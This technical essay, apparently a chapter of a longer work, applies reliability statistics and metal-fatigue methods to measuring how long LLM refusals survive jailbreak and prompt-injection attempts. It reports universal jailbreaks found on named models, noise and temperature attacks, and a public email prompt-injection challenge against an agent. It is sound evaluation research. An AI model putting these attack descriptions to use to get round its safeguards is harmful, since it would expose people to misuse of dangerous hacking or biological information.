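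The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the time needed varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives about 30 minutes for one developer's recent model and 5 hours for another's. The type of request mattered even more. On a single model, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' targeted work on safeguards and little of it to models becoming more capable. Davies also calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

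It is rough partly because each figure is a single waiting time. If both times came from the same exponential distribution, the probability that the longer one would be at least r times the shorter is

2 / (1 + r).

For 7 hours against 10 minutes, r is 42 and the probability is 4.7%. For 5 hours against 30 minutes, r is 10 and the probability is 18%. So two equally strong safeguards could differ tenfold in a single test without anything unusual having happened. (Times for a skilled team are probably more regular than an exponential distribution, which would make these ratios stronger evidence than the formula suggests.)

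The experts' methods support the view that the second safeguard was better. The first system was broken with an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first expert succeeded in the standard phase, while the second had to enter the innovative phase. The 40-fold ratio therefore compares two different kinds of work, and it would be wrong to read it as one hazard divided by 40.

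More recent figures are still in hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

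OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because the six hours were for hacking and the seven were for biology, which developers have defended most heavily. Six hours may even be a considerable improvement, since categories outside biology took about ten minutes on one earlier model, though it's unclear how much hacking requests contributed to that ten-minute figure.

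Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The New York Times describes the institute's testers responding to a refusal by sending thousands of automated prompts, which might take little of their own time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. As more of the search is automated, a safeguard that holds for the same number of machine hours could last fewer expert hours, so testers should report both.

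### Universal jailbreaks as common-cause failures

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for one event that disables several parts at once, such as a flood that stops both the main pump and its backup. A universal jailbreak similarly defeats the safeguards on many requests at once. Before an attacker finds it, each request may have a p of 0.1%. Afterwards, p is high for all of them because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, such jailbreaks extract harmful information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it.

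This matters most when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a harmful project requires 20 answers, each with a p of 0.1%. Without a universal jailbreak, the attacker needs 20,000 attempts on average. With one that works 80% of the time, the attacker needs about 25 attempts, plus the hours spent finding it. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. It can be passed on, so the next attacker may not need to spend those hours.

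The average failure rate doesn't show whether failures have a common cause. Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests each day, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the failures are independent, about ten requests succeed each day, and there is almost never a day when none do. If they all depend on one universal jailbreak, all 100 requests succeed on about one day in ten, and none succeed on the other days. The average is ten successful requests a day in both cases.

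A model that Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967 combines the two kinds of failure. Let each request have its own hazard λ per hour, and let u be the hazard per hour of finding a universal jailbreak that breaks them all. The probability that one particular request is still unbroken after t hours is exp(−(λ + u)t). The probability that all n requests are still unbroken is

exp(−(nλ + u)t).

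If the failures were independent, u would be multiplied by n as well. With λ = 0.0001, u = 0.1 and n = 100, the chance that all 100 requests hold for seven hours is about 46%. Assuming independence would put that chance at practically zero, even if each request's hazard were correctly measured at 0.1001 per hour.

By the same formula, when u is much larger than nλ, testing 100 requests gives little more information about u than testing 10, because they all fail at the same moment. A team that finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours has produced one observation of that waiting time, however many requests it then breaks. To estimate u with any precision, testers need several teams that start from scratch and don't share findings until they have all finished.

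## Fatigue testing applied to refusals

The number of attempts a safeguard withstands means little unless the tester also states how strong the attempts were. Engineers have the same problem with metal fatigue, in which repeated loads start and grow a crack in a part until it breaks, even though the part could easily bear any one of them. They have tested for fatigue since the 1800s, and some of their methods also apply to refusals.

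### How engineers test metal

A fatigue machine repeatedly bends or stretches a specimen at a fixed stress (force per unit of area) and counts the cycles until the specimen breaks or reaches a preset limit. Engineers call a specimen a run-out if it reaches the limit without breaking. A run-out is a censored observation, like a request that has not failed when testing stops. Testing more specimens at other stresses gives the S-N curve, a plot of stress against cycles to failure.

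The simplest formula for the curve is Basquin's law of 1910,

N = A × s^(−B),

where N is the lifetime in cycles at stress s, and A and B are constants that depend on the material. On logarithmic scales it is a straight line. If B is 10, raising the stress by 10% shortens the lifetime by a factor of 2.6, and doubling it shortens the lifetime about a thousandfold.

Specimens of the same material can have very different lifetimes at the same stress, and the scatter usually grows as the stress falls. Meeker, Escobar and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions*, give the example of a titanium alloy used in aircraft. At the lowest of four stresses, 28 of 37 specimens had not broken when their tests ended after 30 to 47 million cycles. Meeker and colleagues complain that some engineers still omit run-outs or treat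 them as failures. Either mistake makes lifetimes look too short, as in the invented test of requests A to E.

### Attack strength in place of stress

Drawing an S-N curve for refusals requires an attack with adjustable strength, such as Biroli's random noise. In a side experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, he collected 5,000 answers to each of 100 requests at six noise levels and used Granite Guardian to judge them. The noise levels below are relative to the lowest, and the median lifetimes are calculated from the median p.

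| Noise level | Median p | Median lifetime in attempts (about) | Typical factor between requests' p | Requests that never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 690 | 5.0 | 14 of 100 |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 140 | 3.9 | 3 of 100 |
| 1.6 | 2.9% | 24 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.2% | 21 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 3.9% | 17 | 1.7 | 0 |

(The typical factor is the ratio of p between two requests one standard deviation apart on a logarithmic scale.)

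The first three rows closely resemble fatigue data for metal. Lifetimes follow Basquin's law with a B of about 7, and both the scatter and the number of run-outs grow as the attack gets weaker. The resemblance ends above a noise level of 2, where more noise no longer shortens the lifetime. Biroli explains that strong noise destroys too much of the request, and the answers start to lose coherence. Most of Granite's flags on this model were false alarms, so the results partly reflect the judge's errors, and the exact value of B is not very reliable.

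Different attacks are harder to put on one scale of strength. Meeker and colleagues require that in any S-N model, higher stress makes failure by any given cycle more likely, at least over the range where engineers use the model. The lifetime curves for two stresses therefore can't cross. But in Feng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, the curves for ADV-LLM and the random text changes crossed by attempt 15. On a single attempt, their fitted Beta curves give ADV-LLM a success rate of about 27%, compared with 15% for the text changes.

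The same fitted curves show why. ADV-LLM has a p above 50% on about 25% of the requests, so it succeeds on those almost immediately, but its p is below 1% on nearly 40%. For the random text changes, these shares are about 7% and 26%, so they start slowly but leave fewer requests out of reach. Because ADV-LLM doesn't stay ahead at every N, it can't have the higher p on every request. Each attack must be stronger than the other on some requests, so no single number for strength can describe the difference. A tester can still draw an S-N curve for one attack at several settings, as long as raising the setting makes the attack stronger.

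### Finding the median strength with a staircase

Engineers often want to know the stress that half of all specimens withstand for a fixed number of cycles. The staircase method, which Dixon and Mood described in 1948, finds this median with few specimens. If a specimen breaks, the next one is tested at a slightly lower stress, and if it survives, at a slightly higher one. The stress levels soon move up and down around the median. According to *upndown Package Vignette 1*, a guide to statistical software for such tests, the method dates from the Second World War, when it was used to find the height from which half of dropped explosives would go off. The guide also describes nine staircase tests on steel gears, with up to 10 million cycles per gear. *Staircase bioassay* (1991) reports that a staircase can need as few as a fifth of the subjects required by older designs with fixed levels.

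For refusals, the tester could allow 100 attempts at each request, then lower the noise for the next request if the assistant complied, or raise it if the assistant refused every time. This would find the noise level at which the assistant refuses half of the requests on all 100 attempts. If the assistant complied with fewer than half of the requests even at the strongest noise, the tester would reach that limit without finding this level.

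The median is also the wrong target for most safety questions. Meeker and colleagues point out that a staircase test gives useful estimates of the median but not of the weakest few percent, because nearly all its trials fall near the median. The test also records only whether each specimen survived, not the cycle at which it broke.

Engineers can't retest a broken gear at a lower stress, but a tester can send the same request again at any strength after the refusal has failed, provided each attempt starts a new conversation. Running a separate staircase for each request would give the tester a threshold for each one, including the weakest.

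### Miner's rule and attempts of different kinds

Real parts bear a mixture of loads. An aircraft wing meets many small gusts and a few large ones. Miner's rule, which Arvid Palmgren proposed in 1924 and Milton Miner made popular in 1945, assumes that each cycle uses up a fixed fraction of the part's life. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress and N₂ at another, and undergoes n₁ and n₂ of them, the rule predicts failure when

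n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1.

The same sum appears when someone attacks one request in several ways. Suppose the attempts are independent, and nᵢ of them have a failure probability of pᵢ. The safeguard survives them all with probability

S = (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … ≈ exp(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)).

The sum in the exponent is the cumulative hazard. Since the mean lifetime under attack i is Nᵢ = 1/pᵢ, each term nᵢpᵢ equals nᵢ/Nᵢ, which is Miner's fraction. For example, 100 attempts at p = 0.1%, 20 at p = 1% and one at p = 10% contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a sum of 0.4 and a survival probability of about 67%.

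A sum of 1 marks the predicted moment of failure for metal, but for refusals it means a 63% probability that the safeguard has failed. The addition follows from probability theory when attempts are independent, but it is only a rule of thumb for metal, because the order of the loads can matter. One large load may start a crack that later small loads extend, or it may compress the metal around an existing crack and slow its growth.

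The sum is only valid for one request at a time. Suppose two attacks each have a p of 10% on half of the requests and zero on the rest. After 20 attempts with either attack alone, 56% of the requests survive, so multiplying the two survival rates predicts that 31% will survive 20 attempts with each. If both attacks work on the same half, the true figure is 51%, because neither works on the other half. If they work on opposite halves, it is 12%. Attacks like the two that Feng and colleagues compared may be more dangerous together than their separate curves suggest, but measuring by how much requires a request-by-request log.

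Harmless messages add nothing to the sum. Feng and colleagues analyze the case of a user who repeatedly attempts one request among harmless messages. If a share q of the user's messages are attempts, N messages have about the same effect as N × q attempts when N is large.

### No crack from one attempt to the next

Miner's fractions stand for real damage in metal. After 900,000 cycles a part may contain a crack that was not there at the start, and its hazard is higher than when it was new. A model that starts each attempt in a fresh conversation carries no such damage. (Messages within one long conversation do build on each other, and there the comparison with damage fits better.)

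This difference determines which precautions work. Meeker and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator limits the life of turbine disks in jet engines. The manufacturer estimates the number of flights by which one disk in a thousand would have failed, takes a cautious lower bound on that number, and retires every disk that reaches the bound. Retirement helps because an old disk is more dangerous than a new one. Replacing a safeguard with an identical copy after many refusals would achieve nothing, because the copy would be just as likely to fail.

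Aging also gives metal a long safe period at the beginning. If the lifetimes of a part follow a log-normal distribution, and the natural logarithm of the lifetime has a standard deviation of 0.5, one part in a thousand fails by about a fifth of the median lifetime. A safeguard with a constant p has no such period, and one attacker in a thousand succeeds within 1/693 of the median. For example, if p is 0.01%, the median is attempt 6,931, but one attacker in a thousand succeeds by attempt 10.

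### Do refusals have an endurance limit?

The S-N curves of some metals seem to flatten at low stress, which would mean that a part lasts forever below a certain stress, called the endurance limit or fatigue limit. In 1914, Stromeyer built this into a formula by replacing the stress s in Basquin's law with s − γ, where γ is the limit, so that the predicted lifetime becomes infinite as s falls to γ. Meeker and colleagues write that most engineers believe in such limits for steel and some titanium alloys but not for aluminium or copper. They add that even if limits exist, γ would vary from one specimen to another.

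For refusals, the counterpart is a request with a p of exactly zero against a given attack. Medical statisticians use cure-fraction models for a similar case, in which some patients will never relapse. If π is the share of requests that can never fail and S₀(N) is the survival function of the others,

S(N) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(N),

and the curve levels off at π. The extra parameter that Feng and colleagues suggested for their forecasts does just this. They have in mind requests that hard refusals, filters or restrictions on the model's output make impossible to obtain.

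The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so apart from rounding, every possible answer has some chance if no tokens are discarded. Biroli did not discard improbable tokens, so the requests that survived his 10,000 attempts must all have had a p above zero. The number of these run-outs also depended on the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4 of 400 with Granite, 25 with the HarmBench classifier and 43 when both had to agree. An analyst who read the run-outs as a cure fraction would report anything from 1% to 11% for the same answers, depending on the judge.

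An answer's probability p is exactly zero only if something rules that answer out. Many services drop the least probable tokens before sampling one, and a filter that always blocks a certain text gives that text a p of zero. But that zero holds only for that wording and that version of the filter.

No finite test can show whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero or just very small. Ten thousand refusals in a row are certain if p is zero and 99% likely if p is one in a million, so seeing them is almost no evidence for either value. A longer test doesn't solve this, because for any number of attempts there is a nonzero p small enough to make an unbroken run of refusals nearly certain. If a survival curve is flat between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, few requests have a p between roughly one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, but those still refused at the end could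 have a p of one in a million.

The titanium data show that run-outs alone are weak evidence that a specimen would never break. Three quarters of the specimens tested at the lowest stress had not broken when testing ended. Meeker and colleagues fitted a model that allows for specimens that never break, and estimated that about 2.5% of specimens at that stress would last forever, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 29%.

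Metal researchers have argued for decades about whether metals have a fatigue limit. *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials* (Bathias, 1999) argues that the S-N curve was mostly unknown beyond 10 million cycles because tests had usually stopped by then. New machines could reach 10 billion cycles in under a week, compared with over six years at 50 cycles per second, a pace more typical of older machines. Bathias (2000) reported that specimens withstand less stress for a billion cycles than for a million, by about 10% for steels and 30% for aluminium and nickel alloys. In *A tribute to Claude Bathias*, Mughrabi and Antolovich (2016) credit this research with experimental proof that there is no fatigue limit at very high numbers of cycles. Meeker and colleagues still count Bathias among the dissenters from the widely held view that a limit exists.

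Engineers don't need to settle the dispute, because they can state a strength for a given number of cycles, such as the stress that 90% of specimens survive for 10 million cycles. Testers of safeguards could likewise report the share of requests that an assistant refuses every time in 10,000 attempts with a named attack. For someone who will never make more than 10,000 attempts, a p of zero and a p of one in a billion are practically the same.

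### Temperature as an accelerated test

When a test at normal loads would take too long, engineers raise the stress so that specimens break sooner, then use the S-N curve to estimate the lifetime at normal stress. Meeker and colleagues note that Basquin's straight line gives a conservative estimate because it usually underestimates lifetimes at low stress. Safeguard testers would like a similar shortcut for rare failures, and the best evidence that one might work is Biroli's experiment with temperature.

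Chemists use Arrhenius's law for the effect of heat on reactions. A reaction has to cross an energy barrier E, and its rate is proportional to exp(−E/T). If all of a model's resistance behaved like that, a failure probability of p(1) at temperature 1 would become p(1)^(1/T) at temperature T. Biroli splits the barrier for each variation of a request into two parts,

p(T) = exp(−α − η/T),

and only η, which differs from one variation to the next, is sensitive to temperature. The fixed part α belongs to the request. It sets a ceiling, since no variation can have a p above exp(−α). At temperature 1, η equals −ln p(1) − α, and putting this into the formula gives

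p(T) = exp(−α × (1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T).

Suppose a variation has a p of 1% at temperature 1 and an α of 1.8, about the average Biroli found for Qwen2.5-3B. Arrhenius's law predicts a p of 0.01% at temperature 0.5 and 4.6% at temperature 1.5. Biroli's formula predicts 0.06% and 2.5%, so p changes less in both directions.

He estimated α for 100 requests using only answers at temperature 1, then tested his formula's predictions by running the same variations at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. At all four temperatures, its errors were between 3.7 and 7.5 times smaller than those of the plain Arrhenius law. The plain law is a weak comparison, though, because it is the same formula with α set to zero. The test also covers only one small model, with Granite as the judge. If Granite's false alarms become more or less common as the answers get more random, some of the measured effect of temperature comes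 from the judge's errors.

Raising the temperature could greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to observe rare failures. With an α of 1.8, a p of one in a million at temperature 1 becomes about one in 18,000 at temperature 1.5, which cuts the mean wait from a million attempts to 18,000. But the tester has to know α to convert the result back to temperature 1. If the true α were 5, the same result at temperature 1.5 would mean a p of about five in a million. Biroli estimates α from how success rates differ between variations, and his fits to single requests need at least three failures. A request that never fails at temperature 1 provides none, and testers would want a shortcut for exactly these requests. They would have to borrow α from other requests and hope that the hardest ones have a similar value.

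Outside testers also can't use this shortcut on Anthropic's recent models, which accept only a temperature of 1. The developer could.

### When a strong attack could stand in for a long weak one

Many tests already use strong attacks because weak ones take too long to succeed. The results are hard to convert into the number of attempts a weaker attack would need. For example, Gray Swan's stronger attacker had a 28% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody can work out from that whether the original attacker, which had failed in 200 attempts, would have needed a thousand or a million.

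Converting between strong and weak results would require testing the same requests with both attacks. A tester could make 100 strong attempts and 10,000 weak ones on each of a few hundred requests, use half of the requests to estimate the relation between the two values of p, and try to predict the weak results for the other half. Testing at least one intermediate strength would show whether the relation is smooth. People would have to check the failures at every strength, especially for the weak attack, where false alarms could outnumber real failures.

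The strong attack also has to break safeguards in the same way as the weak one. Meeker and colleagues give a cautionary example from nitinol, an alloy used in medical implants. At one level of strain, five wires broke early and five much later. Early breaks in this alloy mostly start at tiny impurities. A single curve through all ten results describes neither group well. Similarly, a strong attack that gets around a filter can't be used to estimate how long the model behind the filter would refuse a plainly worded request.

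Even without a conversion formula, a test with the strong attack gives a cautious estimate of the safeguard's lifetime against the weak one, provided the strong attack has at least as high a p on every request. The safeguard will then last at least as long against the weak attack as it did in the test. Feng and colleagues' crossing curves are a reason to check this condition request by request, since an attack with a higher average success rate can still be weaker on many requests.

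The check would also have to be repeated for each new model because developers train models on the attacks that testers use, whereas steel does not change in response to the test. A model trained against the strong attack may resist it much longer but still fail under the weak one as quickly as before.

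## What a test without any failure establishes

If a safeguard holds on every attempt, all the records in the log are censored, and the tester has no failures from which to estimate a hazard or fit a curve. Dividing zero failures by N attempts estimates p as zero, which is hard to believe of a language model. But the tester can still calculate how large p could be before so many refusals in a row would be surprising.

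### The rule of three

With independent attempts and a constant p, the chance of failure reaches 95% after about 3.0/p attempts, when (1 − p)^N has fallen to 5%. Solving N = 3.0/p for p turns this earlier result into a 95% upper bound on p after N refusals in a row:

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred attempts without a failure put p below about 3%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. To show that p is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million attempts without a failure, which would cost about $50,000 at the 1.7 cents per attempt calculated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

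In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao explain that 95% confidence means the software would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test if p were above the bound. The probability that p is below the bound also depends on how plausible each value of p was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The bound covers only failures that the judge would notice, so if the judge catches 85% of them, the bound rises from 3/N to about 3.5/N. A person also has to check anything the judge flags and confirm that it is a false alarm before anyone can report that the test had no failures.

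### The chance of surviving as long again

A developer may care less about p itself than about whether the safeguard will hold for the next N attempts. To answer that, the tester needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each p was before the test. A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After N refusals, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p)^N, and the chance of surviving m more attempts is

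∫(1 − p)^(N + m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^N dp = (N + 1) / (N + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For m = N this is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about one half. So a million clean attempts leave an even chance that the safeguard will fail during the next million. The chance that it holds for the next ten million is about 9%.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it gives a 99% chance that p is above 1%. A tester could instead treat the request as a random draw from a set whose values of p follow a distribution like the one fitted earlier to Claude Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution with a = 0.37. The chance of surviving another N attempts is then about 2^(−0.37), or 77%. The even chance therefore comes from assuming very little about p, and a tester with good reasons to expect a low p can justify a higher estimate.

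### Aircraft software and a billion hours

Engineers debated this question about aircraft software in the early 1990s, when regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a program met such a standard. They derived the continuous version of the result above: after t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no useful prior belief should estimate the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing as t₀/(t₀ + t). To infer a median time to failure of a billion hours, that observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure.

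Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, express the same problem in calendar time. Suppose a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test would take over a million years on average to produce one failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

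Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs and found that discovering the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so only a long run without failure afterward can establish that it worked. A developer who patches an assistant after a jailbreak should likewise restart the count of attempts without a failure at zero, unless there is a good argument that the patch did no harm elsewhere.

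Assistants are much easier to test than aircraft. If an attempt takes ten seconds and the developer runs a thousand at a time, three million attempts take a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli allow for cases where testers can supply inputs far faster than they arrive in use. But a public service can still need aircraft-like reliability. If users send a million harmful messages a day, a 95% chance of a year without any failure requires a p of about 1.4 in ten billion. By the rule of three, showing that p is this low takes about 21 billion clean attempts.

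In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. This made other doubts more important, such as whether the test conditions are right and whether the program that checks the outputs can be trusted. For an assistant, those doubts concern the choice of attacks and the judge.

### Evidence from outside the test

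One reply to these arguments is that nobody starts from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but show how strong the prior evidence has to be. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

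A developer's record is one source of prior evidence. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five models in a row that met the target would give 86%, and only if the sixth resembles the first five.

Another difficulty is that few people can honestly state a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for only part of one and find the worst result consistent with that part. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this approach to the chance of surviving further attempts after a clean test. Suppose a tester starts with confidence θ that p is negligible and doesn't specify how the remaining 1 − θ is distributed. The worst case puts all of that remainder on a single value of p, small enough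 to leave a fair chance of a clean test but large enough to cause a failure later. The worst-case chance of surviving another N attempts then simplifies to 2√θ/(1 + √θ).

| Confidence before the test that p is negligible | Worst-case chance of surviving N more attempts | Worst-case chance of surviving 100 × N more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 83% | 52% |
| 10% | 48% | 11% |

Without the test, the worst-case chance would equal the confidence in the left column. So N clean attempts are good evidence about the next N attempts, but almost no evidence about the next 100N.

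One way to try to avoid the long test is to combine parts and argue from the design that they rarely fail together. If a model and a separate filter each miss one harmful message in a thousand, and they fail independently, both miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning for software, because showing that two parts fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combination directly. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to get past a filter may also get past the model behind it.

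A system is more dependable when its design requires less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which planners could never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needed other protection as well. Similarly, an email assistant with no access to passwords can't leak them, however likely its safeguards are to fail on any one attempt.

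### Clean attempts that lower confidence

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao instead use a model in which each failure is followed by another with probability λ. When λ = 1, the software fails either on every attempt or on none, so if p is 0.01%, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. A filter that always returns the same result for the same text behaves this way when a tester keeps resending one message.

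Software that is ten times better, with a p of one in 100,000 and independent failures, has about a one in 22,000 chance of completing a million attempts without a failure. A million clean attempts are therefore strong evidence for the worse software with linked failures, and a tester who had given it even a small prior chance should begin to suspect it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that p is at most one in 100,000. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that p is below one in 10,000 rises, then falls towards zero. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, this confidence instead levels off below certainty. With 70% confidence that there are no faults and a 5% suspicion of linked failures, no number of clean tests can raise the worst-case confidence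 above about 93%. Once it levels off, more attempts of the same kind can't help, so the tester has to vary the attacks or check the judge.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to try to make it reveal a file of secrets, but nobody succeeded. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, with about 15 lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives a later total of 6,000 attempts and a bill of $500.

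The rule of three puts p below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. This bound holds if the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any pattern of results, and if future attempts belong to the same sequence. Irarrázaval's account shows that the attempts were not exchangeable. The agent kept a memory between emails, and around the 500th it noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it also began to skip emails that looked like further attacks, and Irarrázaval restarted it several times. Later senders faced a warier agent than they would have in an ordinary inbox. If only the first 500 emails count as a test of an ordinary assistant, the bound is 0.6%.

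Many emails were also variations on others. One person sent 20 in four minutes. Counting each of the 2,000 participants as a single independent try would give a bound of 0.15%. (Neither figure is a proper correction, since nobody knows how many independent tries the emails were worth.)

The participants had little chance to learn from the agent's replies. Most attempts were single emails, and Irarrázaval writes that with unlimited credits the agent would have answered every one, letting attackers probe it. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

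A stronger method that nobody tried is a bigger problem for the bound. Suppose a share s of attempts uses a method that works 10% of the time, and the rest never work. The average p is then 0.1 × s, so 6,000 attempts without a failure, which put the average below about 0.05%, show only that s is below about 0.5%. Someone who knows the method can use it every time, so their p is 10% and their median wait for a success is seven attempts. If nobody in the test had the method, the test puts no bound on its success rate.

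Such methods existed for this model in other settings, including the graphical-interface test in which Gray Swan's attacker succeeded on 17.8% of its attempts. That rate can't be used as p for the email assistant, but it shows how much the result depends on the attacker and the task. Willison takes the challenge as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

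### One request or many

All 6,000 emails were attempts to get the same secret. If a tester instead spread 6,000 attempts across many different requests, a result with no failures would support different claims. The table gives 95% upper bounds, assuming that attempts are independent and, for the last column, that requests are drawn at random from a larger population.

| Clean test | Average p of the tested requests | p of any one tested request | Share of all requests that would fail within the same number of attempts each |
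|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 6,000 attempts | 0.05% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 60 requests, 100 attempts each | 0.05% | 3% | 4.9% |
| 6,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 0.05% | 95% | 0.05% |

A result of "no failures in 6,000 attempts" could describe any of the three rows. The first row suits someone guarding a single secret, but it provides almost no evidence about other requests, because the tester has tried only one. The last row suits someone who expects many different people to ask once each. It doesn't rule out failures under repeated attempts, since 0.5% of requests could have a p of 10%, and an attacker who kept trying one of those would more likely than not succeed within seven attempts.

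### A calibrated bound for new prompts

For each untested prompt x, Davidov and colleagues' method gives a number L(x), chosen so that the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than attempt L(x) for, say, 90% of prompts. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to correct a predictor's errors without assuming that the predictor is accurate.

The method first samples many answers to each prompt in a training set and fits a model that predicts quantiles of the lifetime. The quantile q_τ(x) is the attempt by which prompt x has produced an unsafe answer with probability τ. If the chance p of an unsafe answer were 0.1% on every attempt, the 10% quantile would be about attempt 105. With perfect predictions, the 10% quantile would be a lower bound on the lifetime with 90% coverage. Real predictions have errors, so the method uses a separate calibration set to find the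 τ that gives 90% coverage.

Testing every calibration prompt up to its predicted quantile could take too many attempts. Davidov and colleagues therefore decide at random, before seeing any answers, whether a prompt gets its full allowance of attempts or none. The allowance is a quantile somewhat above the expected one, such as the 20% quantile, with a cap. They choose each prompt's probability of being drawn, π, to minimize the average of 1/π within the budget, which reduces the random error. Below its ceiling of 1, π is then inversely proportional to the square root of the allowance, so a prompt with 100 times the allowance is drawn a tenth as often.

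The method gives a weight of 1/π to each prompt that was drawn and failed before q_τ(x), where π is the prompt's chance of being drawn. A prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that received no attempts. The weighted count divided by the number of calibration prompts estimates the share of prompts for which q_τ(x) would be too high. The method raises τ as far as it can while keeping this estimate at or below 10%. It can then compute a bound for a new prompt with one run of the predictor and no answers from the assistant.

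The weights account for censoring, and the procedure does not rely on (1 − p)^N. It depends only on whether the first failure came before the bound, so earlier answers to a prompt may influence later ones in any way. The prompts themselves must be independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee also falls short of 90%, by an amount that grows with the largest weight. By the paper's formula, with 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% certainty about the calibration, the shortfall is about 3 points at best and about 18 if the largest weight is 10.

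The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences cut in half. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, completed the first halves, and a classifier labeled which completions were toxic. Training the predictor used half the prompts, with 500 answers each, which accounted for most of the roughly 30 million answers. Calibration used a fifth of the prompts. Across five runs, the calibrated bounds covered close to 90% of test prompts at every budget, with little variation, and they became higher and so more useful as the budget grew. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler scheme that set limits regardless of the prompt gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

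On simulated data, the uncalibrated predictor erred in the opposite direction, covering fewer than 90% of prompts. Its errors can evidently go either way, which is a good reason to calibrate. But neither experiment tested jailbreaks. The event was a toxic sentence, and no person checked the classifier's labels, so the coverage applies only to toxicity as the classifier labels it.

The 90% is also an average over prompts from the tested distribution. If 5% of prompts always produced an unsafe answer on the first attempt, the bounds could be far too high for all of them and still hold for 90% of prompts overall. An attacker would send only prompts from that 5%. Davidov and colleagues warn that the coverage may not hold within a group of prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. This limits their proposal to apply stronger checks to prompts with low bounds, because a developer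 who relaxed the checks on prompts with high bounds would be relying on the coverage holding within such a group.

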